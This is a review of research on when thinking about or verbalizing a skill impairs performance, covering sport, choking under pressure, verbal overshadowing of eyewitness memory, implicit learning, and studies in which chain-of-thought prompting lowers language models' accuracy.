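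Zeng and colleagues are more optimistic about the average advantage than McKay and colleagues. They used trim-and-fill, an older method that adds imaginary studies until the small ones scatter evenly around the average. It lowered the performance advantage only from 0.38 to 0.29, although it removed 64% of the advantage for transfer. They report that the evidence for external focus holds up after these corrections, but their test in effect checks only whether the average is larger than the amount subtracted. It can't show whether trim-and-fill subtracts enough, which is what the two groups disagree about.

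### Does expertise change the answer?

Zang and colleagues combined 20 trials, with 497 participants, that compared a far external focus with a near one. In one golf study, the far focus was the flight of the ball, the near focus was the face of the club, and the internal focus was the arms and wrists. In the combined results, the far focus was better than the near one by 0.30 and better than the internal one by 0.59.

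Nearly all of this came from experienced performers. The far focus was better than the internal one by 0.94 for experienced performers, while the difference for novices was 0.13 and could have been chance. This contradicts Chua and colleagues' finding that skill level makes no difference. It also counts against the constrained action hypothesis, which predicts that novices benefit too. It fits explicit monitoring theory better, because only experienced performers have a routine to disrupt.

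But that support is weak. Only six comparisons of the far focus with the internal one involved experienced people, and only five involved novices. Five of the 20 trials didn't state the participants' skill level. The studies also defined "experienced" differently, and some of the instructions don't fit their labels. In one golf study, Zang and colleagues classed "focus on your hands gripping the club and the position of your elbows" as a near external focus, though hands and elbows are parts of the body.

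Their main tests for missing studies found no problem, but they didn't apply models like those of McKay and colleagues. They did find signs of bias when comparing the near focus with the internal one, but these disappeared after they removed one golf study.

External focus had no significant advantage in trials that gave separate groups different instructions. This is weak evidence because only three or four trials used that design. The estimated advantage of far focus over internal focus was larger in those trials (1.38), but its interval ran from −0.57 to 3.33.

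A comparison limited to athletes comes closer to testing experts. *Effects of Psychological Interventions to Enhance Athletic Performance* (Reinebo, Alfonsson and colleagues, 2023) included only people who competed at university or regional level or higher. It found four suitable studies of attentional focus, two on baseball and one each on table tennis and golf, with 8 to 16 athletes in each study. The estimate favoured external over internal focus by 0.74, but the difference wasn't significant, and the interval ran from 1.89 in favour of external focus to 0.41 against it.

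The four studies included so few athletes that they could easily have missed a real effect, and their results disagreed sharply. None was preregistered, and none randomized the order of the conditions. The estimate is therefore compatible with a large drop in performance from attending to the movement, no change, or a modest improvement.

### Two different comparisons

The corrections by McKay and colleagues don't apply directly to Beilock's experiments on golfers and footballers or Gray's on batters, because McKay's team reanalysed only the studies that Chua and colleagues had included, and Chua's team had excluded those experiments. In focus studies, both groups think about the task, one about the body and the other about the movement's effect, whereas skill-focus studies compare thinking about the movement with doing an irrelevant task.

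The categories also overlap. Chua and colleagues note that researchers called both attention to a foot while dribbling and attention to the motion of a baseball bat "skill-focused", although the first is internal and the second external. By the same reasoning, Beilock's golfers, who had to notice when the club head stopped, had an at least partly external focus, yet they putted worse. If that result is sound, tracking any component of the stroke, including the movement of the club, may be what hurts experts, and the distinction between body and effect would not explain the harm.

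The athlete-only comparison includes just 49 athletes and mixes the two literatures. Three of its four studies used an irrelevant task as an external focus, so it is partly a summary of skill-focus research. Two of those three were baseball experiments that Gray conducted or contributed to.

### Small samples and strange instructions

Beilock tested ten experienced footballers and 21 golfers. Samples this small can reliably detect only large effects, and they exaggerate the smaller ones they detect. If attending to a movement actually lowered experts' performance by half a standard deviation, an experiment that tested ten people in both conditions would find a significant difference less than a third of the time, and only when the drop in its sample was at least 0.72 standard deviations. If journals published only the significant experiments, every published experiment would overstate the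 drop by more than 40%.

The footballers' results are vulnerable to this because each average comes from only two runs per player. The golfers' loss of accuracy was large enough to detect in a sample of 21, but it may still be an overestimate. Experienced hockey players and batters also did worse when they monitored their movements, so more than one study supports the direction of the effect. But selective publication would also produce a run of small studies that agree, and nobody registered these experiments in advance.

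Many of the "experts" were students or competent amateurs. Mullen and Hardy, for example, tested golfers with handicaps of 12 to 18. This weakens claims about elite performers, but it doesn't obviously create a false effect. According to explicit monitoring theory, attending to a routine should do less harm when the routine is less practised, so better players might have shown a larger drop in performance.

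The instructions are a more serious weakness, because players don't normally call out at the end of a golf stroke or report which way their bat is moving. Toner and Moran (2011), in *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, cite critics who called Gray's task "contrived and arbitrary". Mullen and Hardy had golfers repeat a coaching cue aloud while they putted, which hardly anyone would do in a competition.

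In an essay also titled *Choking Under Pressure*, the philosopher Barbara Montero argues that such tasks may disrupt experts' performance because they require the wrong kind of attention to the skill. A golfer may have a useful way of thinking about her swing that doesn't involve timing its highest point. Having to report may also be a burden in itself, especially for people who move faster. The experiment would then show that an unfamiliar reporting task is distracting, not that experts shouldn't think about their movements.

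The results for the footballers' weaker foot count against part of this objection, since the same reporting task didn't slow it down. Montero could reply that the right foot moves faster, giving players less time to notice which side touched the ball. But in practice runs it was only about a second faster over the whole slalom, which hardly explains why reporting helped one foot and hurt the other. The results don't address her other point, that with either foot, players had to attend to something they wouldn't naturally think about.

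### What happens when experts choose to think

Toner and Moran tried to give golfers a more realistic task. In their first experiment, 14 expert golfers with an average handicap of 2.6 attempted 40 putts from 2.5 metres, 20 of them normally and 20 while correcting a flaw in their own stroke, as golfers sometimes do during a competition. The researchers recorded the club with a motion-tracking system, which also let them check that the golfers had followed the instructions.

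The golfers putted just as well while correcting their technique, although Toner and Moran had predicted they would do worse. The timing of their strokes changed, and the strokes became less consistent. In a second experiment, correcting the stroke again made it less consistent but didn't make golfers putt worse, whereas merely paying attention to the stroke did.

These results fit neither side's account well. Masters's theory of reinvestment predicts harm from deliberate control, which did no measurable harm here. If Montero is right, more realistic instructions might remove the impairment, but attention to the stroke still impaired putting in golfers better than most of those in earlier studies. Correcting the stroke may be less disruptive than monitoring it because a correction gives the golfer a purpose beyond watching. However, a test of 14 people could easily miss a modest drop in accuracy,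 so the contrast needs a larger sample before it can support firm conclusions.

Whether conscious control appears to have disrupted the skill depends on the measure, because the stroke changed but the score did not get worse. Toner and Moran describe similar results from elite weightlifters, who deliberately altered their technique in competition and moved less consistently but still completed their lifts.

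To support her view, Montero draws on the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who argues that people stop improving at a skill once it becomes automatic. For example, most adults tie their shoelaces no better than they did years ago because they no longer think about it. On this view, experts are people who kept thinking about what they were doing. This is a plausible account of practice, but it doesn't settle whether such thinking helps or harms during a performance.

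Montero cites more direct evidence from an experiment by Suss and Ward (2010), in which expert shooters shot as well when monitoring their trigger finger as when attending to something unrelated. She also cites a small diary study in which elite athletes rated increased effort and attention as more effective than other ways of coping with stress. The shooting result counts against the claim that explicit monitoring always harms performance, but the experiment compared two attention tasks, so it cannot show whether both made the shooters worse than usual. The diary study recorded what athletes believed had helped them, which may differ from what actually helped.

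In *Cognition in Skilled Action*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) propose a compromise called *meshed control*, in which conscious thought and automatic processes operate together at different levels. Thought handles the situation and the goal, while automatic processes carry out most of the detailed movement. A footballer, for example, might think about how to draw a defender out of position without thinking about her ankle. Thought plays a larger part when conditions become difficult or unusual. Meshed control is compatible with the finding that monitoring a small component of a movement does harm. It differs from the view that experts perform automatically, mostly in predicting that more conscious control will often help at hard moments in a performance.

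Defenders of automaticity have replied mainly by asking for evidence. Chua and colleagues describe the claim that experts must focus on their bodies to keep improving as "more conceptual than empirically derived". They found that an external focus helped experts as much as it helped other people. That reply is weaker now that McKay and colleagues have reduced the average advantage in the same data to almost nothing. A better reply is that an external focus is a form of conscious thought. A golfer who concentrates on the flight of the ball is thinking hard about her performance. Examples of thoughtful experts therefore do not refute the constrained action hypothesis unless the experts were thinking about their bodies.

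### Pressure in professional darts

Laboratory studies usually create pressure with a few dollars or a video camera, so competition results are a useful check on their findings about choking. Darts works well for this because each player throws alone at a fixed target, and professionals make thousands of throws. In a standard game, the first player to reduce a starting score to exactly zero wins, so pressure rises when the opponent is also close to finishing.

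*Performance Under Pressure in Skill Tasks* (Ötting, Deutscher and colleagues, 2020) analysed 23,192 throws by 83 professional darts players. The players did better under pressure overall, as did nearly all of them individually. *Incentives, Performance and Choking in Darts* (Klein Teeselink and colleagues, 2020) studied 29,381 matches that also included amateurs and young players. These two groups got worse at decisive moments, while the professionals appeared less prone to do so.

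If pressure makes people monitor their movements, and monitoring does the most harm to the most practised routines, professionals should be the most vulnerable group. The darts results suggest the opposite, but they don't refute explicit monitoring theory. Match records don't show where players directed their attention, and professionals may have learned not to focus on their arm movements. People who choke are also less likely to become professionals.

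## Does describing a perception or hunch in words impair it?

Describing a face can make people worse at recognizing it, and a large replication confirmed this. The harm depends heavily on timing. When people described a man just before trying to pick him out of a lineup, 16 fewer in every 100 succeeded than when they gave no description, compared with only 4 fewer when they described him 20 minutes before the lineup. The evidence that describing a hunch impairs it is weaker. People who merely say their thoughts aloud as they work do about as well as people who stay silent.

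A witness describing a face, unlike a golfer watching her wrists, has no practised routine for attention to disrupt, so if describing the face does harm, it must do so in some other way.

### The bank robber

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. In one experiment, participants spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task, then either described the robber in writing or listed US states and their capitals. Immediately afterwards, they tried to identify him in a photo lineup. The right man was chosen by 64% of those who had listed capitals, compared with 39% of those who had described him. In another experiment, people wrote the description first and then waited before seeing the lineup, and the gap was about as large (71% compared with 49%).

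This became the standard example of verbal overshadowing, but later experiments usually found a smaller effect. Statistically significant results were also more common than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that some nonsignificant results went unpublished.

To measure the effect properly, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories with the original video and lineup. Every laboratory registered its plan in advance, so no one could quietly drop an unwelcome result. The shared instructions mistakenly had people write the description straight after the video, although the organizers had meant to copy the experiment in which people waited first. One laboratory noticed the mistake, and before anyone had analysed the data, the organizers decided to run a second round in the intended order. Of the original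 laboratories, 22 took part.

| Order of events | Laboratories | Correct after listing capitals | Correct after describing | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, 20-minute wait, lineup | 31 | 55% | 51% | −4.0 (−7.2 to −0.9) |
| Video, 20-minute wait, description, lineup | 22 | 54% | 38% | −16.3 (−20.5 to −12.1) |

In the second round, describers did worse in all 22 laboratories. In the first, no single laboratory found a difference clearly distinguishable from zero, and ten found that describers did slightly better. Pooling the first round's data revealed a small effect that a count of significant results would have missed.

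The mistake was useful because it showed how much the order matters. But moving the description changed both the time between the video and the description and the time between the description and the lineup. It matters to the police which of these intervals is responsible, because witnesses often describe a criminal some time after the crime but rarely see a lineup immediately after giving the description.

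In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues (2022) had 4,501 American adults either describe the robber or list capitals 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes after the video. Describing the robber made almost no difference to accuracy at 5 or 10 minutes, but lowered it by 7 points at 15 minutes and 6 points at 20. In a second experiment, with 3,174 people, the change came between 12 and 14 minutes. Protzko and colleagues suggest that a memory becomes much more vulnerable to being described at about that age.

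Their design doesn't separate the two intervals either. Everyone saw the lineup 25 minutes after the video, so people who wrote later had less time between writing and choosing. The results do show that writing can impair recognition even when the lineup doesn't follow immediately, since people who wrote at 15 minutes then spent five minutes on a Sudoku puzzle and still did worse. The evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker, because each estimate in the first experiment has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the four results also fit a gradual increase.

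### Perceiving more than one can say

Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, proposed that describing something does harm when people can perceive much more of it than they can put into words. They tested this on 107 adults: 39 novices who drank red wine less than once a month, 43 people who drank it about seven times a month but had little or no formal training, and 25 experts who worked in the wine trade or had taken several wine courses.

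Each person tasted a red wine from an opaque cup. Half then described it precisely enough for someone else to match the wine to the description, while the rest did a crossword. Afterwards, everyone tried to identify the wine among four similar ones.

Only the untrained drinkers did worse after describing the wine, as Melcher and Schooler had predicted. Their explanation is that novices notice little that a poor description could distort, experts have the vocabulary for what they taste, and untrained drinkers have developed a palate but not the vocabulary to describe what they taste.

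This differs from golf and football, where practice itself seemed to make people vulnerable. Describing a taste in words did not impair the most skilled tasters because their training had been partly verbal.

The result is fragile, however, because it appeared with the first wine but not when people repeated the procedure with a second. Melcher and Schooler drew their conclusions from the first. The groups may also have differed in more than their knowledge of wine. To address this, the same researchers later trained people to recognize mushrooms and assigned the type of training each person received. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reports that describing a mushroom harmed recognition in people with perceptual training but helped people who had learned facts and concepts they could put into words.

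### Rules people follow but cannot state

The psychologist Arthur Reber used rules to generate strings of letters that look arbitrary, such as TXS, TSXS and TSSXS. The rules take the form of a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Any route from the start to the finish spells a permitted string. On the route that produces these three strings, T comes first, XS comes last, and any number of S's can come between them. Other routes produce strings such as PTVPS.

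In an *artificial grammar* experiment, people memorize strings that follow a set of rules, without knowing that there are any rules. They then learn that rules exist and sort new strings into those that follow them and those that don't. Most people do better than chance but can't explain well how they do it.

Reber reported in 1976 that people he told at the outset to look for rules took longer to memorize letter strings and sorted new ones less accurately. People who search for rules probably talk themselves through their ideas, so putting those ideas into words may have caused the harm. But searching also leaves less attention for the letters, so these people may have learned the strings less well.

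Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artifical Grammar Tasks*, avoided this problem by asking for a description only after the learning. Students memorized 15 strings, then spent four minutes writing down either the rules they had picked up or the rules of a sport. They then sorted 88 cards, half of which obeyed the grammar. Those who had written about a sport sorted 56.1 cards correctly on average, while those who had tried to state the grammar's rules sorted 47.7, hardly more than the 44 expected from guessing.

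Only 21 students completed the experiment, ten in one group and eleven in the other, so the difference is probably an overestimate, as in the small studies of athletes. Fallshore and Schooler call the evidence preliminary.

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), however, found in *A Case of Syntactical Learning and Judgment* that people who had searched for rules sorted new strings as well as people who had merely memorized. They also had people mark the letters that made each string seem right or wrong, and those letters were enough to account for how accurately people sorted.

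Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, had some people study whole strings and others study only a list of the letter pairs in them. Both groups judged new strings about equally well. People may therefore rely on conscious knowledge of which letters go together. They could describe that knowledge if asked about pairs, but they answer badly when asked for "the rules". If so, artificial grammar is a poor example of knowledge that words cannot capture, and having to state rules may harm performance by making people look for the wrong kind of answer.

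Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) found a clearer case of this in *The Hazards of Explanation*. Participants learned to categorise artefacts in one experiment and people in another. When a conspicuous pattern fitted most examples but had exceptions, participants who had to explain why each example belonged in its category learned more slowly than those who didn't, because explaining led them to look for a general rule and apply it too widely. Explaining didn't slow learning when the pattern had no exceptions. Researchers have since adapted this task for language models, along with the face and grammar tasks.

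A hypothetical child who looks for the reason behind "walked" and "jumped" will soon discover the *-ed* ending, but may keep saying "goed" for longer. She has chosen a way of learning that suits regular verbs but not irregular ones, and hasn't lost any knowledge by putting it into words.

### Jam, flats and gut feeling

Chin and Schooler describe a 1991 experiment in which Timothy Wilson and Schooler asked people to taste strawberry jams. Some tasters listed and analysed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, and their judgements agreed less well with those of experts at a consumer magazine than the other tasters' did. This shows that giving reasons changed people's preferences. It shows that their preferences got worse only if we accept the experts' judgements as the standard, and people can reasonably disagree with experts about which jam they like.

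In *Think Different* (2004), the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis gave people a long list of facts about several imaginary flats, one of which had the most good features. Some people chose at once, some thought for a few minutes first, and some spent the same length of time on a distracting task before choosing. The distracted people did best. Dijksterhuis concluded that the mind goes on weighing the options unconsciously, and that unconscious thought handles many features at once better than deliberate thought can.

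In *On Making the Right Choice*, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested whether people choose better after being distracted than after deliberating. They combined the earlier experiments and found that the advantage of distraction appeared only in those with small samples. They also ran an experiment on 399 people, under the conditions that earlier work suggested would favour the effect, and found that distracted people chose no better than those who had deliberated.

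The failure of this claim is evidence against the idea that conscious thought harms complex choices. It is weaker evidence on whether putting a perception or hunch into words impairs it, because nobody in these experiments had to describe or explain anything.

### Saying thoughts aloud

Psychologists who study problem solving often ask people to think aloud, and they need to know whether this changes the thinking. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that the effect depends on the instruction. A woman adding 36 and 48 may already be saying "six and eight, fourteen" in her head, so saying it aloud adds nothing to the calculation. If she also has to explain why she carries the one, she must think about something she otherwise wouldn't, and that may change what she does next.

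*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 comparisons of people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task in silence, covering nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy; its correlation with performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved accuracy. Speaking of any kind tended to make people slower.

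People did different things in these studies than in the face experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Fox and colleagues included only people who spoke during a task, whereas the witness describes a face after seeing it. Explaining a problem can also help people solve it by making them check their reasoning or notice a pattern. Describing a face doesn't help in this way, because people can't reason from "brown hair, thin lips" to the right photograph.

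Some results still conflict with the idea that thinking aloud is harmless. Chin and Schooler describe a 1993 experiment in which Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks asked people to put their thoughts into words while solving problems. This harmed performance on *insight problems*, which people tend to solve by suddenly seeing them in a new way, but not on analytic problems, which people can work through step by step. Kim (2002) found that thinking aloud harmed the reasoning of East Asian Americans but not of European Americans.

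An average near zero could hide such differences between tasks and between people. Researchers also give the instruction to verbalize in different ways, and a participant who feels she must keep speaking in comprehensible sentences may start to explain herself. The overall result from Fox and colleagues is therefore better evidence about thinking aloud without explaining than about every experiment described as thinking aloud.

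### Three explanations for the harm

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally suggested that people remember their own words instead of the face. Someone who has written "large nose" may then look for a large nose, even if the robber's was ordinary. Some evidence supports this. Chin and Schooler report that the harm was greatest when researchers made people fill 25 lines with description, guessing if necessary, and that people who wrote down more incorrect details recognized the face less well.

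But in many other studies, people who wrote good descriptions were no better at recognizing the face than people who wrote bad ones. Describing one thing can also harm memory for another. In one experiment, people saw a car and a face, and describing the car made them worse at recognizing both. In another, people saw 13 faces and described only the last, yet they had more trouble recognizing the other 12, which a misleading description of the thirteenth can't easily explain.

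Results like these led Schooler to argue, in *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002), that describing a face changes how people look at faces afterward. People usually recognize a face as a whole but describe it one feature at a time. After describing a face, they may still be examining individual features when they view the lineup.

Macrae and Lewis (2001) produced a similar effect without any description. They showed people large letters made of small ones, such as an S made of Js. People who named the small letters were then worse than a control group at identifying the robber, and people who named the large letters were better. Finger found that listening to music or doing a maze after the description removed the harm, presumably by letting people go back to seeing the face as a whole. That would also explain why the description did so little harm in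 the first round of the replication, where people did a 20-minute crossword before the lineup.

This explanation is weakened by a lack of direct evidence. Researchers have mostly inferred the change in looking from its supposed results, and Chin and Schooler acknowledge that few had tried to measure it. The explanation also does not easily explain why people who name a picture while first looking at it later find it harder to rotate in their minds, since they were using words from the beginning. *When do words hurt?* reports that changing the final test's demands can weaken or even reverse the harm.

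In *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024) found the usual harm from describing in 70 ordinary participants but not in 61 people who cannot form mental images. This suggests that describing interferes with something visual, but the result fits both a confused memory and a change in how people look at things.

Clare and Lewandowsky (2004) questioned whether describing a face damages recognition at all. The difficulty of describing someone may make people realize how little they remember, so that they become more cautious and answer that the robber isn't in the lineup. The original lineup always contained him, so that answer was always wrong. When Clare and Lewandowsky removed the robber from the lineup, people who had described him were more accurate than people who hadn't. When they removed the option to answer "not present", the harm disappeared, although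 other researchers have found harm without that option.

Some of the loss in the large experiments looks like caution. In Protzko and colleagues' first experiment, among people who wrote 20 minutes after the video, 39% of describers answered "not present", compared with 23% of those who listed capitals. Of the people who chose a face, 39% in each group chose the right one. But when people wrote 15 minutes after the video, describers who chose a face were right less often than capital-listers who chose one (32% against 39%).

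A proper test needs lineups without the robber, because people who are more cautious should identify fewer innocent men as well as fewer guilty ones. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018) ran four experiments of this kind in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, two with lineups of six photographs and two with a single photograph. The table shows the percentage of people who identified the robber when his photograph was included, and the percentage who identified an innocent man when it wasn't. The innocent-man percentages for lineups are estimates.

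| Test and time of description | Robber identified: capitals / description | Innocent man identified: capitals / description |
|---|---|---|
| Lineup, straight after the video | 49 / 52 | 11 / 9 |
| Lineup, 20 minutes after the video | 62 / 38 | 9 / 7 |
| Single photograph, straight after the video | 65 / 57 | 29 / 18 |
| Single photograph, 20 minutes after the video | 68 / 43 | 25 / 17 |

Describers identified fewer innocent men in all four experiments, as Clare and Lewandowsky's explanation predicts. To separate caution from memory, Wilson and colleagues used confidence ratings to measure how well people could tell the robber from innocent men, however cautious they were. On this measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Describing the robber straight after the video did not detectably impair performance. Describing him 20 minutes later lowered the score for single photographs from 0.77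 to 0.70 and also lowered performance on lineups. Caution is therefore part of the effect, but describing late also made people worse at telling faces apart.

Describing the robber late did not make confident witnesses noticeably less reliable. When witnesses identified someone in a lineup with high confidence, those who had described the robber late were right 91% of the time, compared with 95% for those who had listed capitals, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. When witnesses made high-confidence identifications from single photographs, both groups were right 87% of the time.

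Wilson and colleagues think late descriptions do more damage because they are vaguer, an explanation that returns to the idea that people rely on their own words. Descriptions written 20 minutes after the video contained fewer of the details that distinguished the robber from the other men. The researchers then gave one description each to 128 students who had never seen the video and asked them to find him in a lineup of eight. About nine students (14%) succeeded with the early descriptions, and about two (3%) with the late ones. Choosing at random would succeed about 13% of the time, so even the early descriptions hardly helped.

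## On which tasks do language models do worse when they reason in text?

Written reasoning rarely makes a language model perform much worse. The largest reported losses come from models released in 2024, on three tasks: judging letter strings against unstated rules, matching faces, and learning labels that break an obvious pattern. Newer models mostly show smaller losses, often alongside gains on similar questions. Outside mathematics and logic, written reasoning usually changes accuracy very little.

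### The usual effect of a chain of thought

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested 14 models on 20 datasets and combined results from over 100 earlier papers. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 1,218 comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering. Reasoning in text raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting words or tracking objects. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks combined, models averaged 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

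The group's own tests showed the same pattern. They are a useful check because published papers may favour a fashionable technique. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 41.6 on a harder mathematics set, while tests of common sense and reading comprehension showed little or no difference. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

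Sprague and colleagues don't count chain of thought's 0.7-point advantage on other tasks as a success, because it uses more computation than answering directly. A fair test would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

These averages can hide tasks on which reasoning makes performance much worse, so a loss of 20 points may be less unusual than it looks. Outside mathematics, Sprague and colleagues found no feature of a question that predicted whether reasoning would help.

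### Six tasks from psychology

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which reasoning in text hurts models by adapting six on which psychologists had reported that thinking makes people do worse. They predict a loss when verbal thinking impairs people on a task and the limits that cause the impairment also apply to the model. Having to remember dozens of facts about several flats may overwhelm a person, for instance, but a model can reread them all. They offer this as a rough guide to risky tasks and don't expect it to predict every result.

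In most of the tasks, one prompt asked for the answer alone and another asked the model to reason first. Reasoning first made models do much worse on three tasks. The table lists results for direct answering first and chain of thought second. Higher numbers are better in the first two columns, and lower numbers are better in the last.

| Model | Letter strings, % correct | Faces, % correct | Passes needed to learn labels |
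|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 / 64.4 | 64.0 / 51.2 | 2.9 / 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 / 62.7 | 44.0 / 29.6 | 2.4 / 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 / 67.7 | 97.8 / 94.8 | 2.3 / 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 / 62.0 | 66.0 / 54.6 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 / 57.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Guessing | 50 | 20 | – |

In each problem, the model saw 15 letter strings from an artificial grammar and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. The problems covered 100 generated grammars, with 44 new strings for each. Half of the new strings followed the rules, and the other half had one wrong letter.

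Seven of the eight models tested both with and without reasoning in text scored significantly lower with it. GPT-4o lost 23.1 points, far more than Llama 3.1 70B, which had the next largest loss at 8.8 points. Three of the seven lost only about 2 points. Most of the models that lost little were not much better than guessing even without reasoning, so their scores had less room to fall.

The study's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview always reasons before it answers, and the researchers couldn't switch this off, so they compared its score on 440 strings (57.7%) with GPT-4o's score when it answered the same strings directly (94.0%). Some of the gap could exist because o1-preview is worse at the task for other reasons, but another test suggests that these account for little of it. On what appears to be the same set of strings, GPT-4o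 scored 62.5% with a chain of thought, about 31.5 points lower than when it answered directly.

The loss in accuracy was also fairly stable. Making GPT-4o's choice of words more random hardly changed it. The loss was 23 percentage points on the original grammars, whose diagrams had six nodes, 12 on grammars with five nodes, and 17 on grammars with four. With three nodes the task became trivial, and GPT-4o was always right with or without reasoning in text.

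In one failure, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that all the example strings had seven letters, though several had five or six, and then rejected a permitted string for having six. Psychologists have suggested that people judge such strings by familiar pairs of letters, so the researchers told GPT-4o to look for pairs. Its accuracy with reasoning rose only to 68.4%.

The students in Fallshore and Schooler's experiment worked from memory after trying to state the rules, whereas the models had all 15 examples in the prompt. If reasoning harms both, it cannot harm the models by impairing their memory of the strings. The largest loss in a model's performance was on this task, but the evidence of harm to people is weak because it comes from 21 participants.

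**Faces.** The model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five other pictures. Image-generation software produced the faces for 500 such problems. Everyone in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so the model could not use those features to identify the right person.

All six models that took the test scored lower when they reasoned, though one model's 2-point drop could have been chance. Even when they answered directly, two of the six often replied that all the pictures showed the same person. This made them do worse than guessing, so their results are weak evidence about recognition.

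This task tests matching, since the models had no delay and nothing to remember. In people, the harm depended heavily on when they wrote their description and when they saw the lineup, and the models' task has no equivalent of either.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 problems in which the five people fitted different descriptions, so hair or eye colour could narrow the choice. If reasoning in text does harm because words can't capture a face, it should have done less harm here. Instead, the loss was larger, with accuracy falling from 61% to 32% when GPT-4o reasoned in text. When the task was only to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, accuracy fell from 72% to 62%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 problems.

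**Labels with exceptions.** The model sorted ten vehicles into two classes and learned after each guess whether it was right. One feature, such as whether the vehicle suited a cold or warm climate, gave the right class about 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique number plate, so the model could look up the class it had already seen for that plate. The model went through the list until it got every vehicle right or had made 15 passes.

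GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. The average with reasoning would have been higher without the 15-pass limit, which many attempts reached without success. Reasoning helped on the first pass, when GPT-4o had no earlier answers to look up, but its score then stalled at about eight vehicles out of ten, the number that followed the climate pattern.

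Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning led the model to rely on the pattern and neglect the plates. People who had to explain their answers made a similar mistake, but they explained after receiving feedback, whereas the models reasoned before guessing.

Another version of the task fits this explanation less well. The researchers replaced the plates with a code, 0 or 1, that always gave the correct class. Reasoning towards a general rule should then have worked, because a perfect rule existed. GPT-4o mastered the list in an average of 1.84 passes when it answered directly, but with reasoning it failed to master it within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials.

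In the original version, reasoning no longer hurt GPT-4o's performance when the prompt told it to ignore everything but the plate and check whether it had seen that plate before. With this advice, it learned all 15 test lists by the second pass, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o could therefore reach the answers by reasoning, but by default it reasoned about the wrong feature.

### Where the human pattern did not carry over

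On the other three tasks, chain of thought raised accuracy in some cases, lowered it in others, and sometimes made no clear difference. The table again shows the percentage of correct answers, with direct answering first and chain of thought second. The first column covers one of three sets of sentences. The last two columns cover the flats task, first when the best flat was only slightly better than the next best, then when it was clearly better.

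| Model | Logical conflict | Tilting glasses | Flats, close choice | Flats, clear choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.2 / 93.9 | 38 / 40 | 47 / 45 | 80 / 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 / 67.5 | 42 / 38 | 50 / 62 | 81 / 95 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62.7 / 58.8 | 42 / 38 | 35 / 50 | 72 / 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2 / 68.2 | 35 / 36 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 / 81.6 | Not tested | 42 / 6 | 43 / 20 |
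| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In the logic task, a model read a statement such as "if A, then it is always the case that B" and a second statement, and judged whether both could be true. "A, but not B" contradicts the first statement, while "not B" alone doesn't. People become worse at spotting the contradiction after they explain how both statements could be true. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from near chance to 93.9% when it reasoned in text, and Llama 3.1 70B also improved greatly, but Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 4 to 8 points on the two larger sets of sentences. Liu and colleagues think models gained because their training text contains a lot of formal logic, which the human participants had not studied.

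In the glasses task, models saw a glass of water beside an empty glass of a different shape and chose how full the empty one should be for water to reach both rims when the glasses were tilted at the same angle. People do better at this when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. Reasoning in text made no significant difference for any of the five models, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because models have no experience of movement to draw on. But each model answered only 100 questions, so the test could easily have missed a real loss of several points. The largest apparent loss was 8 points, for InternVL2.

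For the flats task, the researchers had GPT-4o write statements about 80 features and rate how much each would matter to an average tenant. Models then chose among four flats, each described by 80 statements. Reasoning mostly helped, because a model could add up the ratings.

Llama 3.1 70B appears to be an exception, falling from 42% to 6% on close choices. It scored below the 25% expected from picking flats at random because it often failed to return an answer after reasoning. The 36-point fall therefore doesn't measure how well Llama compared the flats, though a user would still be left without a recommendation.

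This task may not meet the first condition, because Nieuwenstein and colleagues could not confirm that deliberating makes people choose worse. If it doesn't, the improvement in models isn't an exception to the human pattern.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever made thinking harmful, which would be a simpler explanation for all three mismatches. A model with restricted memory, for example, might struggle with the flats as people were expected to.

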